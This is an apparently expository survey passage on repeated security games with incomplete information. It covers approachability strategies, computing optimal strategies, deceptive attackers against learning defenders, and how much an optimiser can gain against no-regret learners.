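Conitzer and colleagues obtain the caps from the mathematical dual of the problem that finds the attacker's best split. They then use Blackwell's theorem, which reduces a question about several payoffs to many questions about one. By this theorem, the defender can enforce the caps if, for every weighting of the types, it can keep the weighted payoff at or below the weighted cap. Each weighting gives a single averaged game, and the defender can meet the condition there because the line lies on or above u. Whenever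 the running average payoffs exceed the caps, the defender weights each type by its excess and plays its best mix for the resulting averaged game.

The same idea works when the defender has poorer information. According to *A Primal Condition for Approachability with Partial Monitoring* (2013), Elon Kohlberg built a strategy for the uninformed player in 1975 that caps the payoff separately in every state. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (Perchet, 2011) gives an explicit strategy for a defender who sees only random signals of the attacker's moves.

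### Why the defender cannot trust the attacker's lottery

Conitzer and colleagues point out a flaw in a seemingly easier defence, in which the defender works out the attacker's best lottery, watches for the label and responds to the belief it implies. Nothing forces the attacker to follow the lottery, so once it knows how the defender responds to each label, it can choose the one with the highest payoff for its own type.

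In the partial-revelation game, if the attacker follows its lottery, the defender loses 4.5 after Top whether it plays Center or Right. Suppose the defender always answers Top with Center and, by the same reasoning, Bottom with Left. Type 1 can then commit to Bottom and type 2 to Top, and each earns 9 per round, twice the value of the game. If the defender answers both with Right, each type plays the action that suits it and earns 6.

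The defender does better by tossing a coin between Center and Right. Against an attacker who keeps playing Top, the defender then loses an average of (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5 if the attacker is type 1 and (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5 if it is type 2, so neither type gains by choosing the wrong label. But if type 2 switches to Bottom while the defender is still tossing that coin, it earns 7.5 on average. No fixed reply to a label protects against every such change, so the defender has to keep a running total for each type and adjust.

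The two sides' optimal strategies are therefore quite different. In an example in *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-sum Games* (2021), the informed player signals for a finite number of rounds and then repeats the same mix of actions forever, while the uninformed player uses a Blackwell strategy.

### Computing both sides' strategies

Blackwell's method suits long contests scored by average payoff. Li and Shamma studied short contests, and long ones in which early rounds count for more. For a fixed number of rounds, they found both sides' best strategies with *linear programs*, which optimise a weighted sum under linear constraints.

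Both sides can ignore the uninformed player's past moves, because only the informed player's moves carry information about the secret. The programs therefore grow only in proportion to the number of actions the uninformed player has. They still grow exponentially with the number of rounds, because a strategy must include a response to every possible sequence of attacks. With two possible attacks per round, a 20-round game has more than a million such sequences.

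In a game without a fixed end, each side needs a summary of past play that does not keep growing. The attacker can use the defender's belief, which it can calculate because it knows its own strategy. The defender does not know that strategy, so Li and Shamma have it track one number for each type, called the type's *regret*. This is different from regret in Hedge. A type's regret starts at minus the most that type could earn against the defender's best strategy. Each round, the defender adds what the attacker would have earned if it were that type, then rescales the total to account for discounting. The procedure resembles tracking the running excess over 2.5. When one type's regret is high, the defender concentrates on limiting further losses to that type.

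The starting numbers come from a *dual game*, in which the attacker chooses its own type and receives a bonus that depends on the choice. If the bonus for each type is minus the most that type can earn, the attacker cannot get a total above zero. The defender's best strategy in this dual game is also a best strategy in the original game. Li, Langbort and Shamma (2017), in *Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, explain that these numbers can replace a belief because the uninformed player can always work out the worst that each type could do to it, even though it cannot tell how likely each type is. They extend the method to secrets that change during play in response to the informed player's actions.

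Exact strategies for the endless game are too hard to compute, so each side looks only a limited number of rounds, T, ahead. In Li and Shamma's game, round t has weight λ(1 − λ)^(t−1), so a larger λ means less patience. They prove that by looking only T rounds ahead, either side loses at most 2(1 − λ)/λ times the gap between the value of the endless game and the value of its first T rounds. Each extra round of look-ahead multiplies that gap by at most 1 − λ.

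This guarantee is excellent for impatient players but much weaker for patient ones. At λ = 0.7, each further round removes at least 70% of the remaining gap. At λ = 0.01, with payoffs up to 10, the bound falls below 0.1 only if the players look almost a thousand rounds ahead, and a program that size is far too large for any computer to solve. A defender in a long contest would do better with Blackwell's method.

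### A network that hides its fast channel

In Li and Shamma's example, the defender holds the secret instead of the attacker. The defender runs a network with two channels, one with capacity 3 and one with capacity 1, and only the defender knows which is which. Each round, the defender sends traffic through one of them. An intruder can block a channel at a cost of 1 or watch at no cost. The intruder sees which channel the defender uses but cannot measure how much traffic gets through. The defender's payoff is the throughput plus the intruder's blocking cost.

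Over three rounds the value is 6.57, and 5,000 simulated games averaged 6.58. Calculations from the payoff tables show that simpler plans would give the network less. If it ignored its secret and chose channels by coin toss, it would get 2 per round, or 6 in total. If it used the fast channel openly in the first round, it would expect 2.5 in that round and 1.67 in each of the other two, or 5.83 in total.

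The best plan leaks information gradually. In the first round, the network uses the fast channel with probability about 0.64. In the last round, it always uses the fast channel unless it has already done so in both earlier rounds.

The intruder reacts cautiously. It first blocks each channel with probability 1/2, and after seeing the network use channel 1, it raises the probability of blocking that channel only to 0.54. If the network uses channel 1 twice, the intruder blocks it with probability 0.68, blocks channel 2 with probability 0.04 and otherwise only watches. Li and Shamma explain this jump by the running totals. If channel 1 is the fast one, the intruder has already lost a lot, so it concentrates on limiting that loss.

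They also ran an endless version with λ = 0.7. Its value was about 2.24, and 100 simulated games averaged 2.35, a difference that could easily be chance in so few games. At that λ, the first round alone accounts for 70% of the weight, so the test is weak evidence about patient players.

### How hard the caps are to find

Conitzer and colleagues show that the uninformed player's strategy is easy to construct once the value of the game is known, provided that the averaged game is easy to solve at every belief. In their security games, however, finding the value is *strongly* NP-hard, meaning it stays hard even when all the numbers involved are small. They also show that, unless P equals NP, no general method can approximate the value as closely as one likes in time that grows only moderately with the accuracy required.

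The problem can be easier if the informed side chooses the secret itself, as an army does when it decides where to hide its supplies. Conitzer and colleagues call this the *allocation* model. They found a fast method for cases where all the guards are identical and all the locations are identical, even if some treasures are worth more than others. If only the locations differ, the problem is NP-hard, but it can still be solved quickly when the numbers are small. It is strongly NP-hard if only the locations are identical or only the guards are.

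These results do not particularly favour the side with the secret, which needs the same value to plan its best disclosure. In the classical model, the uninformed side can enforce the caps given by any line that lies above u, so if it cannot find the lowest line, it can use a higher one and accept a weaker guarantee.

### Three locations and two treasures

In the allocation model, the uninformed player does not even know the odds with which the other side chose the secret, but it can still enforce one cap for all types. Conitzer and colleagues' example uses this model, with two treasures, three locations and one guard. The attacker earns 1 if it strikes an unguarded treasure.

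If the attacker strikes only once, the defender hides the treasures at random and tosses a coin to choose which of the two treasure sites to guard. Each location holds a treasure with probability 2/3, and a treasure is unguarded with probability 1/2, so the attacker's expected gain is 1/3.

Repeating this plan would hurt the defender. The attacker would soon notice that one location never has a guard, conclude that it was empty, and strike the other two, earning 1/2 per round. To avoid this, the defender has to choose which location to guard without regard to where the treasures are. Hiding the treasures at random and guarding a random location would give the attacker 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.444.

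The best plan is less even. Let α be (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. The defender always puts one treasure at location A. It puts the other at B with probability α and at C with probability 1 − α. In every round it guards A with probability α and B with probability 1 − α, and it never guards C. The attacker's expected payoffs are then:

- at A, 1 − α, because the treasure is certain to be there and the guard is absent with that probability
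- at B, α × α, because the treasure is there with probability α and the guard is absent with probability α
- at C, 1 − α, because there is never a guard and the treasure is there with that probability

All three equal about 0.382, since α² = 1 − α. The attacker can guarantee itself this much in the long run, so repetition raises its payoff by about 15% over the single strike. Here the defender has the secret and the attacker is the careful learner, which again limits what the defender can gain by hiding it.

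### What the caps leave to the attacker

The two kinds of cap can be far apart. In the three games at even odds, the defender can enforce these limits:

| Game | Complete-information value | Cap with payoffs seen (Hedge, 1,000 rounds) | Long-run cap with only actions seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-server | 0 | 0.19 | 2.5 |
| Full-revelation | 4 | 4.11 | 4 |
| Partial-revelation | 3 | 3.21 | 4.5 |

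If the defender sees the payoffs, it can get close to the complete-information value in all three games, so the attacker gains almost nothing from its secret in a long contest. If the defender sees only actions, it can do no better than cav u. In the long run, this makes no difference in the full-revelation game, but in the partial-revelation game the defender loses an extra 1.5 per round. In the two-server game, even a defender who makes no mistakes loses 2.5 per round indefinitely, although it could stop the attacker completely if it knew which server to guard.

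## The case that the large gains come from naive learners

In the two-server game, a defender who keeps a running total for each type holds the attacker to 2.5 per round, while a defender who learns in a more obvious way can lose twice as much.

Suppose the defender assumes that the attacker hits the valuable server 90% of the time. After each hit, the defender uses this assumption to update its belief by Bayes' rule, then guards the server it thinks is more likely to be the valuable one. Server 1 is the valuable one. The attacker knows how the defender learns and alternates between the servers, starting with the worthless one.

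| Round | Belief that server 1 is valuable | Defender guards | Attacker hits | Attacker earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Either | Server 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | Server 2 | Server 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.5 | Either | Server 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | Server 2 | Server 1 | 10 |

Under the defender's assumption, a hit on server 2 is nine times as likely if server 2 is the valuable one, so the first hit lowers the defender's belief that server 1 is valuable from 0.5 to 0.1. The defender then guards server 2, and the attacker takes 10 from server 1. This second hit is equally strong evidence in the other direction, so the belief returns to 0.5 and the cycle repeats. The attacker earns 10 every second round, an average of 5 per round.

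No other sequence of attacks does better in the long run. The attacker gains from hitting server 1 only while the defender's belief in server 1 is at or below 0.5, and each hit raises that belief. The attacker then has to lower it again by hitting the worthless server, so only about half of its attacks can gain anything.

An attacker that ignores the defender's learning soon earns almost nothing. If it always hits server 1, it earns nothing after the first round. If it hits server 1 nine times in ten, as the defender assumes, it can expect about 7 in total, however long the contest lasts. The defender's method therefore works very well against the attacker it was designed for, but against one that plans ahead it is no better than tossing a coin every round, which also limits the defender's loss to 5 per round.

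### What the naive defender gets wrong

Any figure above 50% produces the same cycle as 90%, because one hit on each server always cancels out and the hit on the worthless server always draws the guard there.

Randomizing the guard doesn't help the defender much either. Suppose the defender guards each server with a probability equal to its belief that the server is valuable. The attacker can first hit server 2 twice, which lowers the belief in server 1 to 1/82, and then alternate, beginning with server 1. Each hit on server 1 now meets the guard with probability only 1/82, so the attacker averages about 4.9 per round. The two opening attacks earn nothing, but they hardly affect the average in a long contest.

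The defender is wrong about how the attacker behaves. A defender that knew the attacker's plan would learn the attacker's type from the first hit, because only an attacker that wants server 1 begins with server 2. The defender would guard server 1 from then on and lose nothing.

The naive defender also overlooks evidence that its model is wrong. After twenty rounds the attacker has hit each server ten times. If attackers hit the valuable server 90% of the time, as the defender assumes, an even split would have a probability of about six in a million, whichever server was valuable. But Bayes' rule only compares the two types, and the record is equally unlikely under both, so the belief stays at 0.5. A defender who also checked whether either type could plausibly have produced the record would discover the error, though it would still need a better model.

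### Deception in randomly generated games

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much it matters whether the defender expects deception. In their model, a defender with a limited number of guards protects several targets over a few rounds. The attacker's type is random, with known probabilities. Each target has a reward and a penalty for each side, and the attacker's amounts depend on its type. The attacker gets its reward if it attacks an unguarded target and its penalty if it attacks a guarded one. After each round, each side sees what the other did.

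They looked for a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, a pair of plans in which each side's plan is the best reply to the other's after every sequence of moves that can arise, and the defender applies Bayes' rule to the attacker's actual plan. Unlike the defender who assumed 90%, the defender in such an equilibrium never works from a false model of the attacker.

To compute an equilibrium, they proved that there is always one in which both sides react only to the attacker's past moves, which greatly reduces the number of histories to consider. They then used a solver to minimise the largest violation of the conditions that make each plan a best reply. If that violation is zero, the plans are an equilibrium. Solving time still grows quickly with the length of the game. Two-round games with ten targets were manageable, but three-round games took more than 24 minutes with only five targets.

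For the experiments, they drew rewards at random between 1 and 10 and penalties between −10 and −1, and they averaged each data point over 220 games. They counted an attack as a lie if another target would have paid more in that round. Three conditions affected how often the attacker lied:

- *The prior.* The attacker lied most when the defender was genuinely unsure of its type. One misleading attack does little to change the mind of a defender who is already nearly certain.
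- *The number of targets.* The attacker lied more when there were more targets, which gave it more ways to mislead and more to gain by it.
- *The number of guards.* The attacker lied less as the number of guards approached the number of targets. If every target has a guard in every round, there is no guard to draw away.

In three-round games, the attacker lied somewhat more in the first round, since it had longer to profit from the lie. An attacker that lied in the first round tended to lie again in the second, while one that started honestly switched to lying mainly when the defender had initially thought its type unlikely.

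The most relevant comparison used three-round games with two types and five targets. In the first case, the attacker always took the best immediate payoff and the defender expected it to. In the second, the defender still expected this, but the attacker planned its deception in advance. In the third, the defender allowed for deception and both sides played the equilibrium. The attacker's gains and the defender's losses were significant when the defender did not expect deception and drastically smaller when it did. Nguyen and colleagues plot these results but do not quantify the change, and three rounds are too few to show what happens in a long contest.

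Nguyen and colleagues also found a setting where the attacker may have no reason to lie. In a *leader–follower* or *Stackelberg* game, the defender commits to its guarding odds each round, and the attacker sees the odds before it chooses a target. They studied the smallest such game, with two targets, two types and one guard. They assumed that all rewards are positive and all penalties negative, and that the defender does not randomise over which odds to commit to. They proved that this game has an equilibrium in which the attacker always takes its best immediate payoff. The theorem does not establish whether the same game also has equilibria with deception, or whether the result extends to larger games.

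### Pretending that the game is zero-sum

Even in a game with two targets and one guard, an attacker can gain from deception if the defender assumes that the attacker's behaviour reflects its true preferences. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies a defender who tries different guarding odds, observes which target the attacker picks each time, and works out the attacker's preferences from those choices. The defender then settles on the odds that are best against an attacker with those preferences.

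In Gan and colleagues' example, the defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either target, while the attacker gains 3 from target A and 1 from target B. Neither side gains or loses anything if the attacked target is guarded. A defender who knows these payoffs guards A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, so attacking either target gains the attacker 3/4 on average. They assume, as is usual in this field, that an indifferent attacker picks the target that is better for the defender. The attacker therefore attacks A, and the defender loses 1/4 on average.

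Suppose the attacker behaves throughout as though A were worth only 1. The defender concludes that both targets are equally attractive and guards each with probability 1/2. The attacker hits A and earns 3/2, twice as much as before, while the defender's loss doubles to 1/2. Hitting A does not give the attacker away, because an attacker who really valued A at 1 would be indifferent between the targets.

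Under the pretended preferences, the attacker seems to gain exactly what the defender loses, so the defender believes the game is zero-sum. Gan and colleagues prove that the attacker can always do best by leading the defender to its *maximin strategy*, the guarding probabilities that give the defender the best guaranteed payoff against any attacker. If that strategy guards every target some of the time but none all of the time, pretending to have zero-sum preferences is one of the best ways to do this.

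The maximin strategy depends only on the defender's own payoffs, so a defender who ends up playing it has learned nothing useful, but loses no more than if it had never tried to learn. The naive defender in the two-server game can lose more, because it moves its guard in response to every attack and the attacker can keep exploiting those moves.

To simplify the analysis, Gan and colleagues ignore what either side gains or loses while the defender is learning, reasoning that the learned odds will apply for much longer. They also assume that the attacker keeps up the pretence afterwards, even when it would rather attack a different target. An attacker who dropped the pretence at the right moment might gain more.

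### A policy that rewards honesty

The defender can respond by changing how it uses the information. In the example, if an attacker seems to value both targets equally, the defender could guard A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.49. An attacker who really had those preferences would strictly prefer B, so one who is pretending to have them must attack B to keep up the pretence. Attacking B earns it only 0.51, less than the 0.75 it would have earned by being honest.

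Changing one reply is not enough, because the attacker could pretend that A was worth 1.01 instead of 1. The defender would then guard A with probability just over 1/2, and the attacker would earn 1.49. Gan and colleagues therefore have the defender commit to a *policy*, which specifies a reply to every set of preferences the attacker might display, and the attacker knows this policy when choosing what to display. They score a policy by the ratio of what the defender gets to what it would have got against an honest attacker, using the attacker type for which that ratio is lowest.

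For a finite list of possible types, they found a fast way to compute the policy with the best such ratio. Under that policy, no type gains by pretending to be another. For an infinite or unknown list, they propose a simpler rule. When several targets are equally attractive to the attacker, the defender picks one at random, favouring those where the defender loses least, and makes tiny changes to its guarding odds to steer the attack there. The attacker then cannot count on being steered to the target it secretly wants.

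Gan and colleagues simulated games with up to 50 targets and 100 possible attacker types, and found that how much a defender lost by ignoring deception depended on which types were possible. The defender lost very little when all the types were drawn at random. It did much worse when they added the zero-sum type, which every other type had a reason to imitate. In those games, the best policy sometimes got the defender nearly as much as it would have had against an honest attacker.

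### What can be secret in a zero-sum game

Neither study's games are zero-sum in general. Nguyen and colleagues draw the two sides' rewards and penalties independently. Gan and colleagues assume only that the attacker wants its attacks to succeed and the defender wants them to fail. In their example, the attacker gains 3/4 from the deception, but the defender loses only 1/4.

If a game really is zero-sum, a defender that knows its own payoffs can work out the attacker's by reversing the signs, so the attacker has no private preferences to hide or fake. Gan and colleagues' trick is to persuade the defender that it faces a zero-sum opponent, and an attacker who really is one gains nothing from it.

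If the attacker in a zero-sum game knows something the defender does not, that secret must concern the defender's own losses. The two-server game meets this condition because the company does not know which server it would suffer from losing. For example, the attacker might have found a flaw that lets it copy the files on one server but not the other. In poaching, rangers know how much the loss of a rhino or an elephant would matter to them, so a gang's private preference for ivory means the game is not zero-sum. If the gang knows where a herd is and the rangers do not, its secret concerns the rangers' own losses, and a zero-sum model could fit.

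The two studies show that an attacker can exploit a defender who trusts what it sees, but the size of the effect in their games is weak evidence of how large it would be in zero-sum contests.

### Exploiting a predictable rule

An attacker with no secret can still profit from the way a defender learns. In *matching pennies*, each side picks one of two options. The attacker wins 1 from the defender if the choices differ and loses 1 if they match. Both sides know the payoffs, and the value of the game is 0.

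Suppose the defender uses *fictitious play*, also called Follow-the-Leader. In matching pennies, the defender then copies whichever option the attacker has picked more often, and picks option 1 when the counts are level. An attacker who knows this rule can predict each choice and win every round by picking the other option. In the first round, the defender picks option 1 and the attacker picks option 2. The defender then switches to option 2, and the attacker picks option 1. The counts are now level again, so the same two rounds repeat.

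Over the whole contest the attacker has used both options equally often, so a defender who had stuck to either one would have broken even. The defender's regret therefore grows by 1 every round. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, note that fictitious play is not a *no-regret* algorithm, which is one whose average regret shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) gives a similar example with several attacker types. An adversary chooses the order in which the types appear and how heavily they attack, so that a defender who relies on past frequencies keeps choosing badly and accumulates regret in proportion to the number of rounds.

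### No-regret learners in zero-sum and other games

A no-regret learner randomises and changes its probabilities gradually, so it is much harder to exploit. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked how much a player, which they call the *optimiser*, can gain if it knows how its opponent learns. In a zero-sum game, the optimiser's average payoff against any no-regret learner cannot stay above the value of the game. This follows from the regret bound behind Hedge.

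In other games the optimiser can do much better. They measure its gain against the *Stackelberg value*, which is what the optimiser would get by committing to fixed odds and letting the learner make its best reply. In their example game below, the first number in each cell is the optimiser's payoff, the second is the learner's, and ε is a small positive amount.

| Optimiser plays | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
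|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. If the optimiser commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner replies with Middle and the optimiser gets −2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it gets at most 0 on average, whatever the learner replies.

Yet the optimiser can average about 1 per round by playing Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. Deng and colleagues assume a *mean-based* learner, such as Hedge, which nearly always chooses an action whose total payoff so far is close to the best. During the first half, Left builds up a small lead, Right stays at 0 and Middle loses 1 per round. When the optimiser switches to Bottom, Left soon loses its lead. Middle is now the best reply, but its total needs the rest of the game to recover from the earlier losses. So the learner plays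 Right for nearly all of the second half, and the optimiser collects 2 per round.

The learner has almost no regret, because always playing Middle would have earned it −1 per round in the first half and 1 per round in the second, a total of 0. The learner gets 0 from playing Right, so the optimiser's 2 per round does not come from the learner. In a zero-sum game, the optimiser's gain would have to come from the learner, and the loss would appear in the learner's regret.

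A stricter standard of learning prevents this. *Swap regret* measures how much the learner could have gained by using some other action every time it used a particular one. In the example, the learner would have gained about 1 per round in the second half by replacing Right with Middle. Deng and colleagues prove that a learner whose average swap regret shrinks to zero holds the optimiser to the Stackelberg value in any game. Assos and colleagues cite later work showing that no other learners guarantee this. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) makes the same distinction between learners that an opponent can and cannot manipulate, for games with known payoffs. For a learner with only two actions, ordinary no-regret learning already guarantees low swap regret.

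### What remains to be gained in zero-sum games

A no-regret learner can still lose something in a zero-sum game of limited length. Assos and colleagues calculated how much an optimiser can win from Hedge, which they call multiplicative weights. In matching pennies, the optimiser again alternates between its options. When it has played both equally often, the learner chooses between them with equal probability and the optimiser breaks even on average. The learner then favours the option it has just seen, so the optimiser plays the other one and earns tanh(η) on average, which is close to the learning rate η when η is small.

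The optimiser thus gains tanh(η)/2 per round, with the same attack pattern that works against the naive defender in the two-server game. The gain depends on how far one attack moves the learner's odds. At η = 1 it is 0.38 per round. As η grows, the gain approaches 0.5 and the learner behaves increasingly like fictitious play. With η set to one over the square root of the number of rounds, the optimiser gains about 16 in total over 1,000 rounds and about 50 over 10,000, so its average gain per round falls from 0.016 to 0.005.

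A learner that starts by playing every action with equal probability and learns very slowly takes a long time to abandon bad actions. In the meantime, the optimiser gains just by repeating its best fixed strategy. Assos and colleagues show that, if both sides can adjust continuously, the optimiser can gain at most ln(m)/η in total this way, where m is the number of the learner's actions and η is its learning rate. Playing in separate rounds adds at most η/2 per round when payoffs lie between −1 and 1.

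*No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the analysis to *follow-the-regularised-leader* rules. These rules, which include Hedge, favour actions with good records but penalise odds that are too concentrated. The optimiser can gain in two ways. If it repeats a fixed strategy, it gains an amount proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, provided the learner has some actions that are bad replies to that strategy. The learner has no such actions in matching pennies. If the optimiser alternates between strategies, it gains an amount proportional to η times the number of rounds, and the paper proves that this is possible with high probability in randomly drawn games. The learner does best to balance the two losses by setting η near one over the square root of the number of rounds. The optimiser's total gain then grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

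These calculations assume that the learner sees its payoffs exactly. A defender who estimates its losses from incomplete reports would learn less predictably, but *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that this often does not protect it. In the paper's model, the learner's records contain random errors and its learning rate falls over time. An optimiser that repeats one fixed strategy gains no more than a constant total, but one that adapts its play to the learner's rule can still gain a total that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. This holds for common kinds of error, as long as the learner's average response can be exploited.

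In a long zero-sum contest, the defender's choice of learning rule matters far more than the attacker's skill in exploiting it. But the defender in the two-server game cannot use Hedge or similar rules, because it sees only actions.

### How much the attacker has to know

To exploit a learner in these ways, the attacker must know the learner's rule, as well as the learner's payoffs, to predict what the rule will do. In a zero-sum game, the attacker can work out the learner's payoffs from its own. For other games, *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) proves that an optimiser cannot always guarantee itself the Stackelberg value if it knows only that the learner has one of two possible sets of payoffs. For some pairs of games, any method that achieves this value in one game falls short by a fixed amount per round against some no-regret learner in the other.

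Computing the best sequence of moves can also be too hard. Assos and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can approximate it arbitrarily well against fictitious play in general games. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) finds that planning a whole sequence of moves against a given no-regret learner can also be hard. In zero-sum games, though, simple patterns such as alternation capture much of the available gain.

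*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) shows how a party that lacks information can steer learners if it can pay them. This party, the *mediator*, does not know what the players want and sees only how each round ends. To find out, it offers a player a bonus for one action over many rounds. The bonus must be larger than the advantage of the player's best alternative if the player mostly takes that action, and smaller if the player mostly refuses. By varying the bonus to narrow the range between these cases, the mediator can estimate the player's preferences as precisely as it likes.

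The mediator then uses recommendations and further payments to guide the players towards the outcome it likes best among those where following its recommendations is in each player's interest. Over T rounds, the distance from that outcome shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/4), and average payments shrink roughly in proportion to T^(−1/8). Halving the limit on average payments takes about 256 times as many rounds.

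This is nearly the reverse of the two-server game, because the side without the information steers the side that has it. The method works because Yorulmaz and Başar assume that the players are no-regret learners. A player who kept refusing attractive bonuses to disguise its preferences would build up regret, so the assumption rules out the kind of deception that an informed attacker might try. Defenders also cannot normally pay attackers for each choice of target, so the method offers them little direct help.

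### Learning from data that may be false

*Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games* (Butler, Nguyen and Sinha) proposes a defence for cases where many attackers contribute to the same records. Rangers often cannot tell which gang left which traces, so they fit one model to all the traces. In this model, called *quantal response*, attackers choose better targets more often, but not always. A single number describes how reliably they do so. One fully rational attacker adds misleading attacks to the records to distort the defender's estimate of that number.

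Butler and colleagues first calculate, for any true value of the number, which false value the deceptive attacker would want the defender to learn. They then work backwards from the defender's estimate to the true values that could have led to it. They prove that these values form an unbroken range, and they find its ends by repeated halving. The defender then chooses the guarding odds with the best worst-case result over that range. In their experiments, the defender did significantly better this way than by trusting the estimate, and the deceptive attacker gained less from its deception.

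This defender still learns something, because the range excludes some possibilities. But the calculation takes the ratio of deceptive to ordinary attacks as given and assumes that the deceptive attacker expects a naive defender. Butler and colleagues defend the second assumption with evidence that people rarely reason more than a few steps ahead about each other. An attacker who expected the correction could choose different false attacks, and the true value might then lie outside the range.

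A defender can also avoid the problem by not learning at all. In *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the defender a fixed rule that sets the odds of guarding each target based on what both sides did in the previous round. With the right odds, the rule forces the two sides' long-run payoffs to satisfy a linear equation the defender has chosen, whatever the attacker does. False signals cannot mislead this defender, because it draws no conclusions from them. But it needs to know both sides' payoffs to work out the rule, and in the two-server game only the attacker knows them.

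## How the gain depends on what the defender sees and how long the secret lasts

The attacker in the two-server game can average 5, 2.5 or 0 per round, depending only on what the defender learns after each attack. Much of the disagreement over whether hiding information helps the attacker comes from writers assuming different defenders, contests of different lengths, and secrets that go out of date at different speeds.

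### Seeing nothing, seeing attacks, seeing damage

If the defender sees neither the attacks nor the losses, it can do no better than toss a coin each round. The attacker therefore hits the valuable server every time and averages 5 per round. It has no reason to hide what it knows, because the defender can't learn from its attacks. An attacker without the secret would average 2.5 against the same defender, so the secret adds 2.5 per round for as long as the contest lasts.

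If the defender sees each attack but not the damage, the running-total rule limits the attacker to 2.5 in the long run, and the attacker can guarantee that much by tossing a coin.

If the defender also learns after each round whether it lost anything, the first loss reveals the secret, and the attacker's expected total gain is at most 5, however long the contest lasts.

| What the defender sees | Attacker's best plan | Long-run average |
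|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Hit the valuable server every round | 5 |
| Attacks | Toss a coin each round | 2.5 |
| Attacks and damage | Hit the valuable server at once | 0 |

Hiding pays only in the middle case.

### Incomplete records

Most defenders see something between these cases, such as a log that misses attacks or records them wrongly. Aumann and Maschler extended their theory to players who see only a signal that depends on the actions. Renault explains in *The value of Markov chain games with lack of information* (2006) that a strategy is non-revealing in this extension if it leaves the defender's belief unchanged, even if the attacker's actions depend on its type. The attacker can therefore use its secret to the extent that the signals do not reveal it.

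Random errors in the log do not raise the attacker's long-run value. Suppose the log names the right server with probability 0.6 and the wrong one otherwise. If the attacker favours the valuable server, that server will appear more often in the log, and over a long contest the defender will notice. The attacker can keep the log uninformative only by attacking both servers at the same rates whatever the type, so the long-run value is still 2.5.

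Errors in the log do give the attacker more time. If the attacker always hits the valuable server and the defender guards whichever server appears more often in the log, the attacker's expected total is 5/(2r − 1)², where r is the probability that an entry is right. This is 5 with a perfect log, as before, about 8 at r = 0.9, and 125 at r = 0.6. An attacker that picks a server by coin toss earns 2.5 per round, so at r = 0.6 it needs up to 50 rounds to overtake open attack.

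An attack that leaves no informative trace is much more useful. Suppose the attacker can also break in quietly, so that the log does not record which server it entered, but a quiet attack on the valuable server earns 6 instead of 10. If the attacker uses its secret to attack the valuable server quietly in every round, both types of attacker produce the same log and the defender's belief stays at 1/2. The attacker then averages 3 per round, more than the 2.5 it would average otherwise. If quiet attacks earned less than 5, it would do better to choose a server by coin toss and attack it in the ordinary way.

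### Which case fits an attack on a network

Attacks on real networks can fall into any of these cases. Ransomware attackers encrypt the victim's files and demand payment, so the victim soon knows what it has lost. An intruder who copies documents leaves the originals in place, so the company may find the break-in in its access logs but not learn what the intruder wanted until the documents turn up elsewhere, if ever. If the company keeps no logs, it may notice nothing.

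Conitzer and colleagues assume that the defender learns of the damage late, in which case the value of the secret depends on the length of the delay. If the defender sees the damage from each attack 50 rounds later, it has only the attacks themselves to go on during the first 50 rounds. The attacker can gain at least 125 in that time by tossing a coin, compared with a total of 5 when the defender sees the damage immediately.

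So an attacker has the strongest reason to hide what it knows when it is stealing from or spying on an organisation that records access well but cannot tell what it has lost. In the two-server game, good logs halve the long-run loss of a defender who previously saw nothing. The defender can eliminate the remaining loss only with information about the damage or about what the attacker is after.

### Contests of a few rounds

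When the defender sees only attacks, the attacker can still average more than 2.5 per round in a short contest by tossing a coin until the last round and then using its secret. The table compares this plan with the best possible averages, which Jacquemet and Koessler calculated for contests of up to five rounds.

| Rounds | Best average | Average from hiding until the last round | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|
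| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 10.00 |
| 4 | 3.21 | 3.13 | 12.86 |
| 5 | 3.07 | 3.00 | 15.36 |
| Limit | 2.50 | 2.50 | |

The simple plan stops being optimal at four rounds because the attacker can reveal a little information without reducing what it earns later. With three rounds left, it can expect a total of 10 as long as the defender's belief is between 3/7 and 4/7. In the first of four rounds, it therefore hits the valuable server with probability 4/7 instead of 1/2. The defender's belief that the attacked server is the valuable one rises to 4/7, and the attacker earns 2.86 in that round instead of 2.5. Over five rounds, it can choose its first target by coin toss and then follow the four-round plan.

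These gains are small. Over five rounds, an attacker who follows the best plan gets 2.86 more in total than one who knows nothing, and 2.5 of that comes from a single open attack at the end.

The length of the contest matters even less in the partial-revelation game. Over two rounds, an attacker that plays openly already averages the long-run value of 4.5. The best average is still 4.5 in longer contests, but open play no longer achieves it.

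### How fast the short-run advantage fades

Aumann and Maschler also found a limit on how far the value of an n-round game can exceed cav u. To earn more than cav u, the attacker has to act differently depending on its type, and this changes the defender's belief. In *The Maximal Variation of Martingales of Probabilities and Repeated Games*, Neyman (2012) gives the limit on the attacker's total extra payoff as the largest absolute payoff in the game times the total distance the defender's belief can be expected to move. This distance is the sum of the sizes of the changes in each type's probability over all rounds.

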